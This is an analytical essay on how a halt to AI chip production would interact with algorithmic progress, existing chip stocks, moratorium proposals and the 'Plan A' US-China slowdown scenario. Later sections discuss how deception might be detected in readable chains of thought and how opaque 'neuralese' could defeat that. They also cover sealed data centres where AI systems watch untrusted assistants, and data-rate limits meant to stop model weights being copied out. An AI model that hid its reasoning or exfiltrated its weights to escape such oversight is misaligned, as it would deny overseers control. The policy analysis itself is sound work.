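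Using figures from another version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought reports that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, as compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought infers that a fixed cap on training compute would last longer than the usual threefold estimate implies, which weakens the case for banning research alongside it.

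The 13-month figure isn't a forecast of progress during a halt. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, which developers already have, and a halt would fix training runs at today's size, many millions of times larger than earlier runs. Progress would depend on how many undiscovered methods work at that size. There could be fewer than in the past, but there could also be more, because larger runs may have made whole families of unexplored methods practical.

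### When better methods have to wait for chips

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a simple model to show how far scale dependence could go. The usual formula multiplies training compute C by efficiency A. In their extreme alternative, and with suitable units, capability is

C × min(A, C)

so better methods help only until A reaches C. Suppose both are 100, which gives a capability of 10,000. If researchers raise A to 1,000 during a halt, capability stays at 10,000. If chip production then resumes and C also reaches 1,000, capability rises to a million, compared with 100,000 if nobody had found the better methods.

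Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past experience might exaggerate how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well in larger runs and had little reason to look for ones that help only when the number of chips is fixed. A long halt would lead them to look for such methods, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, and it could let progress continue on a fixed stock of chips even if most past gains depended on growing compute.

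A halt could also prevent some discoveries. A method that is very valuable at large scale may look unremarkable or even worse than the old one in a small test, so researchers may abandon it before trying it in a large run. The Transformer took only eight chips to develop, but much of its present value appeared later, as developers built larger models. If researchers made a similar discovery during a halt, they could use it right away in runs of the existing size, but its advantage would not keep growing as the Transformer's did.

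### How much a halt would slow progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* combines the effects of compute on training and on research. It predicts the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A system has a one-month horizon at 50% reliability if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a month. The model has two equations:

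Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, F is the function relating it to effective compute, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

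The paper's forecast assumes that compute growth slows from about 2028, based on OpenAI's own projections. Under that assumption, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts.

The same equations can give a rough estimate of how much methods would improve if experiment compute stopped growing but researchers kept using all the chips they had. The next table shows the results, assuming that experiment compute and efficiency had both been growing threefold a year. That corresponds to λ/β = 1, close to the 0.95 that the paper cites for OpenAI.

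| Years after the stop | Compute keeps growing | Stop, with λ and β at 0.5 | Stop, with λ and β at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold | 4.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 5 | 243-fold | 14-fold | 6.5-fold |

Research would slow gradually, because the installed chips would still support many experiments while each further gain became harder to find. Efficiency would slightly more than double in the first year. In the earlier staged example, stopping chips first and stopping research first leave the frontier at the same level when efficiency exactly doubles, so here the two orders would leave it at nearly the same level. The longer-term effect is much larger. Chips and methods together normally bring about tenfold progress in a year. Under the halt, that much progress would take four to eight years, compared with 25 months if methods kept improving threefold a year.

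The calculation leaves out scale-dependent methods. It also relies on the paper's assumption that experiments alone determine the pace of research, which rules out a rapid acceleration driven by AI researchers. In a version of the paper's model that includes human staff, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, ending compute growth would eventually cut the time horizon's growth by about 90%. But this version assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and a company could add AI researchers much faster.

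### Stopping in 2027 or 2029

The AI Futures Model includes both compute and AI labour. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A calculation posted in an online forum used the model to estimate what would happen if experiment and training compute stopped growing at different dates.

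| Compute growth stops | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth two years earlier delays the Automated Coder by a further eight years, partly because a stop leaves existing chips in use. In the model, experiment compute grows about threefold a year now and twofold a year by 2030, so companies would have around seven times as much at the start of 2029 as at the start of 2027.

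The stop also takes time to affect research. In the model, ten times more experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as effective, and compute supplies roughly 70% of the yearly growth in research effort. Without that growth, software progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal pace, and averages about half its normal pace over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop growing, which removes about half of the remaining progress. Together these slow AI progress to about a quarter of its normal speed, so if the stop begins in 2027, the three years left before the Automated Coder become twelve. If it begins at the start of 2029, the remaining 1.2 years become only 2.2, because research has little time to slow down.

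Even the later stop would postpone superintelligence by nearly four years, from 2031 to 2035, because most of its effect comes after the Automated Coder. A government that missed the earlier date would therefore still have a reason to act.

The dates are rough estimates. The figure of 2.5 comes from interviews and surveys, not from experiments in which companies changed their researchers' supply of chips. A halt to production would also take longer to work than the calculation assumes, since the leading companies could first buy or rent chips from other users.

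### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Human staff have grown slowly compared with chips, so the past may be a poor guide once AI systems can do most of the research. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI did without detailed human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a leading company's existing compute could support the equivalent of millions of such researchers.

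Whether AI systems doing research would speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips depends on the returns to research. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, these systems can improve themselves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite estimates in which each doubling of effort yields 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency. Without other bottlenecks, that would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives compute about two thirds of the weight in research, according to a summary of the post. That would cut the return on extra labour to about a third, which is less than one doubling of efficiency per doubling of effort, and progress on fixed chips would slow down.

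Tadepalli's simulations left out this limit. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. During a halt, any further increase would have to take compute from experiments, customers or final training runs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, progress would accelerate even without more compute or human labour. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since early 2025. That figure is probably too high, since it relies on engineers' own reports of working four times faster, but the effect of each point appears to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues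 also describe a METR experiment that gives some reason to expect limits. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model quickly found cheap improvements, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt.

Parker Whitfill worked on four of these studies, including the time-horizon forecast, and several use the same estimates of OpenAI's spending. Their agreement that compute could be a bottleneck is therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

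### A breakthrough that needs little compute

A hardware halt offers no protection if somebody finds a very different approach that needs few chips. Barnett's list shows that this is possible in principle, since researchers developed about half the methods on it with no more than eight H100s' worth of hardware. Participants in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Model also argued that methods would eventually let one machine do what now takes a data centre. A halt would delay such a breakthrough without preventing it, though it might also hasten it by giving researchers a reason to look for such methods.

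The inventors could then run many copies on the chips already installed, as in Shulman and Sandberg's original overhang.

Others in the discussion replied that finding such a method is much harder than using it. People who were given a method for building superintelligence and ten years to study it could probably make it work in a single data centre, but they might never find the method without training ever larger models and studying how those models behave. Developers also already have a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute, because compute is one of their largest expenses. Academic researchers have worked with few chips for years and have found many useful methods, but they still depend on large companies to train the leading models.

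No one can estimate the chance of this kind of breakthrough from the record of ordinary improvements. A government worried about such a breakthrough would have to restrict research as well, or remove enough existing chips that even a much better method could not produce a dangerous system.

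## What a halt to chip production leaves in place

A halt to chip production cuts off the supply of new chips, but owners can keep using the ones they already have. Most of those chips would last for years, and developers could use far more of them for training than they do now.

### The installed stock

Epoch AI counts the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Only 12 to 16 million were running, because buyers need some months to install new chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) found that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in twelve months. At about that rate, the total would reach roughly 50 million by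 the end of 2026.

Other figures are somewhat higher. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the roughly 60 largest sites amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though the count includes sites still under construction. The calculations below use 50 million.

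According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. This is slower than the seven-month doubling in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. At the newer, slower rate, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of the stock instead of 70%, and a government that waits a year to stop production faces 2.5 times as many chips instead of 3.3 times.

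Most of the stock is in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the compute added since 2022 there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute in late 2025 and Meta about a tenth.

The companies that train the leading models rent much of the computing power they use. By Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the chips then running.

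The computing capacity in use would keep rising for a while after chip production stopped. If installation takes three months, companies will have about 10 million H100-equivalents not yet in service at the end of 2026, enough to increase the capacity in use by a quarter.

### How long the chips last

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the lifespan of an AI chip at "several years", but calls the exact figure controversial and says many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Owners sometimes retire a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. Under a halt they would have no newer chips to install, so they would probably keep old ones until they broke.

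In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faulty chip memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. Some of the faulty chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, but Meta's chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

Suppose instead that every chip works for exactly L years and then dies. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year before the halt, the share of the stock still working t years after it is

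(1 − 2.5^−(L−t)) / (1 − 2.5^−L)

The table applies this to a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, with a constant 9% yearly loss for comparison.

| Years after the halt | Five-year lifetime (millions) | Seven-year lifetime (millions) | 9% lost each year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 49 | 50 | 46 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 41 |
| 3 | 42 | 49 | 38 |
| 4 | 30 | 47 | 34 |
| 5 | 0 | 42 | 31 |

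In all three cases, at least three quarters of the stock is left after three years, because most of it was new when production stopped. The cases differ sharply after that. With a fixed five-year lifetime, most of the chips fail within about two years of each other. Real chips would fail over a longer period, and owners could strip broken servers for parts, so the stock is unlikely to collapse completely in year five. But a halt of more than five years could shrink it a great deal, even if no chips were confiscated.

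Until then, better methods would more than make up for the lost chips. On the earlier estimates for a fixed stock of chips, efficiency would rise 6.5-fold to 14-fold in five years. With 31 million H100-equivalents left, effective compute would be roughly four to nine times its starting level, or somewhat less if the shrinking stock also slowed experiments.

### Larger training runs without new chips

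The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A halt to chip production would end that kind of growth, but a developer could still make its next run much larger by moving chips from other work.

Final training runs use 10% to 25% of a company's R&D compute. If the company splits its compute evenly between R&D and serving customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, those runs use 5% to 12.5% of the total. If it stopped its experiments and gave all its R&D compute to final runs, it could train with 4 to 10 times as much. If it also stopped serving customers, it could train with 8 to 20 times as much, equal to eighteen months to two years of growth at the old rate. Epoch AI likewise expected in its 2025 analysis of lead times that developers whose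 compute stocks were growing more slowly could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute.

A company can move its chips from experiments and customers to a training run only once. Without experiments it would stop finding better methods, and without customers it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply, so each chip a company withdrew from customers during a halt would lose it more revenue than it would today. Most companies would probably take chips from experiments first, but one that believed the next model would put it permanently ahead might take them from customers as well.

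Companies can also get chips from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had bought the Colossus 1 chips to train its own models, and they alone added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025. The forecasts for stopping compute growth in 2027 or 2029 left out deals of this kind, so a halt would probably take longer to constrain the leading companies than those forecasts suggest.

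Longer runs would become more attractive too. A developer normally has little reason to train one model for a whole year, because a run that starts later can use more chips and better methods. Suppose it has to deliver a model by a fixed date, and that it cannot change the chips or the methods once the run has begun. If the chip stock multiplies by G each year and efficiency by M, the run that ends with the most effective compute lasts

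1 / (ln G + ln M) years

If the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, the best length for a training run is six months. If the chip stock stops growing, G is 1 and the best length rises to eleven months. If the halt also slows the improvement of methods to about 2.1-fold a year, it rises to sixteen months. A run of eleven or sixteen months would perform about two or three times as many operations as a six-month run on the same chips. This gain overlaps with the one from moving chips into training, because the 8- to 20-fold figure already includes a full year of computing.

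### Training across many sites

A company that wants to use all its chips in one run also has to connect them. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and xAI is aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. But nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute is outside the 60 or so largest sites. During a halt on production, a company could still truck its chips to one large building, but that would take time and the building would need a great deal of electricity. Alternatively, the company could train across several sites at once.

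In ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In a test with eight groups, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Google also trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several of its own data centres.

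Training over the ordinary internet is further behind. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents. By March 2026, a project called Covenant had used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a 72-billion-parameter model in a similar way. That is about eight times as much compute in less than a year and a half, but still only a two-hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

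If governments stop only chip production, the companies with the most chips can link a few very large sites over private cables, as they have already begun to do. Training over the internet would matter more if governments also closed the large sites, because anyone who wanted to continue would have to use many small ones.

### Buying before the deadline

Anyone who expects a halt to chip production has a reason to buy chips before it starts, since existing chips will become more valuable once nobody can make more. Chinese companies stockpiled chips ahead of American export controls for much the same reason.

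The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, because manufacturers need years to add capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. Within one year, a rush of orders would therefore mostly raise prices and change who gets the chips. The richest companies, which are largely the ones that train the leading models, would end up with a larger share.

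Ordinary chip production during the notice period is a bigger problem than a rush to buy chips before the halt. With a year's notice, a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would grow to 125 million at the normal rate of production, and a rush that raised output by a tenth would add only another 7.5 million. A government could avoid most of the damage by stopping production on the day of the announcement, or by allowing companies to install only the chips they already owned that day. An international halt would be harder to keep quiet because governments would have to negotiate it first, and long public negotiations would warn buyers just as an announcement would.

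### From construction bans to dismantling

The proposed restrictions on hardware would affect the stock of chips in very different ways. The mildest have made the most political progress. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law regulating AI. It would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, according to Keegan's *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes the bill as also covering changes to existing sites. According to an Associated Press story carried by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

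The sponsors' reasons for a moratorium overlap only partly with the overhang argument. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez mentions an existential threat from AI, but also surveillance, deepfakes and rising electricity bills. More than two hundred environmental groups have also asked for a national moratorium.

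Lawmakers in at least eleven states had also proposed pauses on data centre construction by the time of the federal bill. St. Charles, a city in Missouri, banned construction for a year in August 2025. AlgeriaTech's *The Federal Moratorium Proposal* reports that Maine's House of Representatives gave initial approval in April 2026, by 82 votes to 62, to a ban on data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Maine's limit would still allow a 20-megawatt site, which could hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, judging by the power that OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025.

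A ban on data center construction reduces the number of new chips going into service in the area it covers. It does not affect existing chips, and the factories, most of them in Asia, keep producing more. A company can respond to a ban in Maine by building in another state, or to a nationwide ban by building abroad, unless the export ban in the federal bill prevents it from getting chips there. If the export ban worked, manufacturers would have to cut production or stockpile chips until the moratorium ended and new data centers were built.

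A halt to chip fabrication, like the one Knaan Harpaz proposes, would leave existing chips in service but stop new ones from being made. Production could not easily move elsewhere, because few companies can make the chips or the machines used to produce them. The main gap is China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so a halt without China would leave a much smaller industry running, though it would be the only one still growing.

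In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a measure that would limit the use of existing chips. Governments would prepare the means to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years, and use it at a critical moment to give people more time to prepare. Large AI machines would contain a component that let them run only with fresh weekly approval from three international bodies, which would have to approve either every machine or none. Withholding approval would switch the machines off without destroying them. Cutting a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents by 90% would leave 5 million, fewer than the world had at the end of 2024.

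Such a cut would do more, and sooner, than any halt on production. But if factories kept working, a very large overhang would build up. After two years of growth at the current rate, the world would own more than 300 million H100-equivalents, and the usable amount would jump more than sixtyfold on the day the approvals resumed. Stopping production during the cut would reduce the jump to tenfold. A country could also escape the cut by making chips without the component.

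Krueger's plan would remove both the existing chips and the means to replace them. Governments would close the leading chip factories and the firms that equip them, compensate the owners, and buy back chips from anyone who handed them in, perhaps well above the market price. They might also monitor people with the relevant skills to prevent secret production. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to persuade other countries to join.

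| Proposal | Effect on chips in use | Effect on new chips | Could it move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data centre moratorium | None | Stops installation in new US sites; production continues | Yes, unless export rules hold |
| State or local moratorium | None | Stops installation in new local sites | Yes, or to another state |
| Stop to fabrication | None | Stops production | Only slowly, except where a country outside the halt already makes chips |
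| Buterin's temporary cut | Switches off 90–99% for one to two years | None, unless governments add a halt | Yes, to countries that make chips without the control |
| Krueger's dismantling | Removes them | Stops production | Only slowly, but a country that stayed out would gain a large advantage |

Of these, only dismantling would leave no large reserve of chips behind, and it depends on finding them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Their owners are unlikely to sell them in a buyback at an ordinary price. If 660,000 were gathered in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five days, but they are probably scattered over many sites, which would make them much less useful. Dismantling the large data centres could therefore still achieve a lot even if it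 missed several per cent of the chips. Dismantling would also require governments to inspect chips, which a halt to production does not.

### The cost to ordinary uses

The main objection to all these measures is that chips have many uses. The same hardware can train a dangerous model, recommend videos or help a biologist predict the shape of a protein. At least half the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and perhaps more than 60%, was outside the five leading developers. Epoch AI lists speech and image generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems among the likely uses of that compute. OpenAI used about half of its own compute to serve roughly a billion people. Final training runs take only a few per cent of the world's AI compute, so a government that halts chip production to prevent larger runs also holds back nearly everything else people do with AI.

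The harm would also fall unevenly. When supply stops and demand keeps rising, prices go up, and the users with the least money drop out first. CNAS already worries that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists, and wants Congress to spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives them access to compute. A company racing to build the most powerful model can outbid a hospital or a university. A halt might therefore hurt the safest uses of AI most, while the companies with the largest stocks of chips made windfall gains. A halt would also hurt the wider economy. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP, and many construction firms and suppliers depend on it. This is why *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* prefers limits on R&D compute.

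Defenders of a halt on chip production can reply that existing services would continue at first. Hospitals would keep the systems they have, and OpenAI could go on answering the same billion people. Services could even grow, because better methods let each chip do more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that these methods bring a threefold gain each year. The gain would probably shrink under a halt, but even a twofold yearly gain would let the same chips do twice as much work after a year.

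A government also can't easily exempt harmless uses. Colossus 1 passed from one leading developer to another by contract, and a cloud company could just as easily rent chips bought for video recommendations to somebody training a frontier model. To prevent this, officials would have to monitor what every large owner does with its chips, but a hardware halt is attractive because it requires less such monitoring.

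The reply works much less well for the harsher proposals. Buterin's 90% cut would leave less compute than the five leading developers combined used at the end of 2025, so most current services would have to close or shrink. Krueger accepts this loss and argues that consumers would give up little besides AI itself, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. His position is reasonable for somebody who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, but it will not persuade somebody who wants AI for medical research. It is also unclear how TSMC could close its most advanced factories and still supply everyone who needs chips for phones and laptops.

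A government could protect ordinary users better by combining a halt with a limit on research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap on capabilities R&D gives customers 2.7 times as much compute without any new chips. At the recent rate of growth, that makes up for about thirteen months of lost production. After three years, the stock without a halt would have been nearly sixteen times larger, and reallocating the existing chips could not make up the difference.

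## Letting compute grow while algorithms are held back

The main alternative to restricting hardware first is for governments to hold back algorithms first while the chip stock keeps growing. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, takes this approach. The AI Futures Project introduced it in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than the authors would expect without a deal. They want to spread the last stretch before superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

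After a six-month shutdown of large-scale AI research in 2029, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also trace existing chips and move them into data centres that the other country's inspectors can enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies then continue training models under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and researchers use AI systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

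The compute stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, compared with 2.5-fold a year now, and then 1.3-fold to twofold a year until 2040. Algorithms keep improving too, but more slowly. One author assumes about half of the progress during the deal would still come from algorithms and data. Another thinks nobody could solve alignment without discovering some better methods along the way.

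### Why guard chips rather than ideas

Inspectors can count chips as they leave the production line, and guards can protect the buildings where the chips run. But a better training method may be a single insight that a researcher can memorise. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways an attacker could get hold of such an insight, many of them through people. Its stronger levels of protection require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on how researchers work.

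*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three sets of rules. If companies published nearly all their research but kept their model parameters and many of their datasets private, about 67% would leak. If researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and auditors released only edited reports, 47% would leak. The share would fall to 14% if researchers could neither leave nor send anything out. The authors call these guesses very rough and say they are not security experts.

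They recommend publishing. Strict secrecy would be extremely difficult, and it would leave a few officials and auditors to judge whether a new model was safe, with no help from outside experts. Publishing also gives companies less reason to race, because a company gains little from a new method that every competitor can copy at once. And a company can stop working on a dangerous idea when it can see that nobody else is pursuing it.

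In the online discussion of the scenario, a commenter replied that the first company to use a method would still profit for a while. Another said that the chance to publish attracts researchers, so openness might even speed up discovery. The second commenter also said that one co-author has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Regulation might fail to hold algorithms back. A third commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a dataset meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become more capable. By the time a small American agency has raised the matter with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique, and no government wants a diplomatic crisis. The commenter doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress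 more than twofold, and trusted governments much more to control chips and factories.

Chips also get past controls, though. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, and they make up roughly a third of the country's compute. Plan A's inspectors would miss a similar number, since 1.5% of today's stock of 50 million chips is 750,000.

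A growing stock also makes inspection harder. Suppose the two governments want to be sure that nobody is hiding more than 1% of the 2030 stock. In 2030 they have to account for 99% of all chips. Once the stock has grown 100-fold they have to account for 99.99%, and after another 100-fold for 99.9999%. With inspectors at the factories, new chips would be much easier to track than old ones, but inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. The equipment for that is at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a firm that builds such equipment, describes a pilot on a single rack of chips and a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The estimate in the Astral Codex Ten post is that the technology will take one to two years to develop.

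A hidden cluster is less valuable when there are more chips in the open. One author argues that 100,000 secret chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A because everyone else would have so many more. If the rest of the world had dismantled its chips, the same cluster might be enough to reach superintelligence first.

### Paying for safer methods with compute

The authors also want more compute so that developers can use methods that are safer but less efficient. Current reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can check for signs of deception. A model could probably reason more efficiently by passing long lists of numbers, instead of text, from one step to the next. Researchers call this neuralese, and nobody can read it directly. Companies in a race have a reason to develop it anyway, since a competitor might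 do so first.

Under a deal, the two governments could ban neuralese and let developers use extra chips to make up for the lost efficiency. If the chip stock has grown 100-fold and a safer method is ten times less efficient, a developer that adopts the method still has ten times the effective compute it started with. Without that growth, the switch would have left it with a tenth.

This justifies only as much extra compute as the safer methods need. If readable reasoning reduced efficiency by a factor of three, a compute stock three times as large would make up for it. Plan A's stock grows about 10,000-fold by 2040, so most of that growth needs another justification, such as reaching higher capabilities without new algorithms or making people richer.

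The authors answer that stronger AI would do much of the safety research. One of them thinks the work might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and that a slowdown is therefore only as useful as the research done during it. If researchers had paused before the Transformer was invented, they could have spent years studying systems that it would later replace. By this reasoning, five years with many capable AI assistants could reduce the danger more than ten years with weak ones would.

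Those assistants might be untrustworthy. Under Plan A they would work inside sealed data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them. People and other AI systems would keep testing the security by acting as attackers. The Astral Codex Ten post says this would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan caps AI capability at the top human level until the research is done.

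The transparency supplement would limit the data leaving a research site to about a megabyte a second, mainly to stop anyone from copying a model's parameters. At that rate, someone could copy out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters in about twelve days. The limit would work well by itself for models hundreds of times larger, but for a trillion-parameter model, inspectors would also have to notice what the traffic contained.

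The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years. The estimate is 50% for ten years of plain limits on compute with no exemption for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. The 95% assumes good execution, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to a government that tried Plan A and did it badly.

### What a breakdown would release

The authors do not expect the deal to be secure. They estimate about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. One of them separately estimates a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the companies inside the deal, or comes close enough to force them to act.

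If the risk of a breakdown is the same every year, a 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year, and the chance of a breakdown in the first three years is 19%. More than three fifths of the ten-year risk comes after 2033, and by then the stock has already grown 100-fold.

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research group Forethought objects mainly to this growth. It starts from the scenario's growth rates, which the AI Futures Project gives in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for three years, which comes to 2.1, or roughly 100-fold by 2033. It then grows at that rate for one more year and by about 0.2 a year for the next six, which adds 1.9, or roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

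Forethought combines this with the AI Futures Project's estimate that an intelligence explosion would run five times faster for every tenfold increase in compute. With 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, it would run 5², or 25, times faster. By 2040 compute would have grown 10,000-fold, giving a speed-up of 5⁴, or 625, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In the scenario, compute could grow by anything from 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2034, so the speed-up in 2040 could be as low as 240 or as high as 1,600.

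More projects could also start one. After 100-fold growth, a company with 1% of the world's chips would have as many as the whole world had in 2030. Each government would have more rivals to worry about and a stronger reason to move first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. Forethought contrasts this with a world in which a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%. In that world, Plan A could supply the missing compute and create the danger it was meant to prevent. One of the plan's authors agrees that a breakdown of the deal could easily leave the world worse off than no slowdown, unless the countries had prepared a way to get rid of the chips.

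### How reliable the fivefold figure is

The 600-fold speed-up comes from raising an uncertain estimate, a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute, to the fourth power, so small errors in the estimate become large. In the AI Futures Project's own model, ten times more compute for experiments makes research 2.5 times as effective. The fivefold figure may be higher because the extra chips could also run more AI researchers. Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, implies a factor of 3.2 for the same tenfold increase.

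| Speed-up per tenfold compute | Speed-up in 2033 | A one-year explosion takes | Speed-up in 2040 | A one-year explosion takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 58 days | 39-fold | 9 days |
| 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 37 days | 100-fold | 4 days |
| 5-fold | 25-fold | 15 days | 625-fold | 14 hours |

Some steps also take a fixed time no matter how many chips are available. A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gave the example of a test whose result arrives after a week. Researchers can run a thousand such tests at once, but they still have to wait a week to learn from any of them. If such waiting took up only 5% of the original year, or 18 days, speeding up everything else 25-fold would shorten the explosion to 32 days, and speeding it up 625-fold would shorten the explosion to 19 days.

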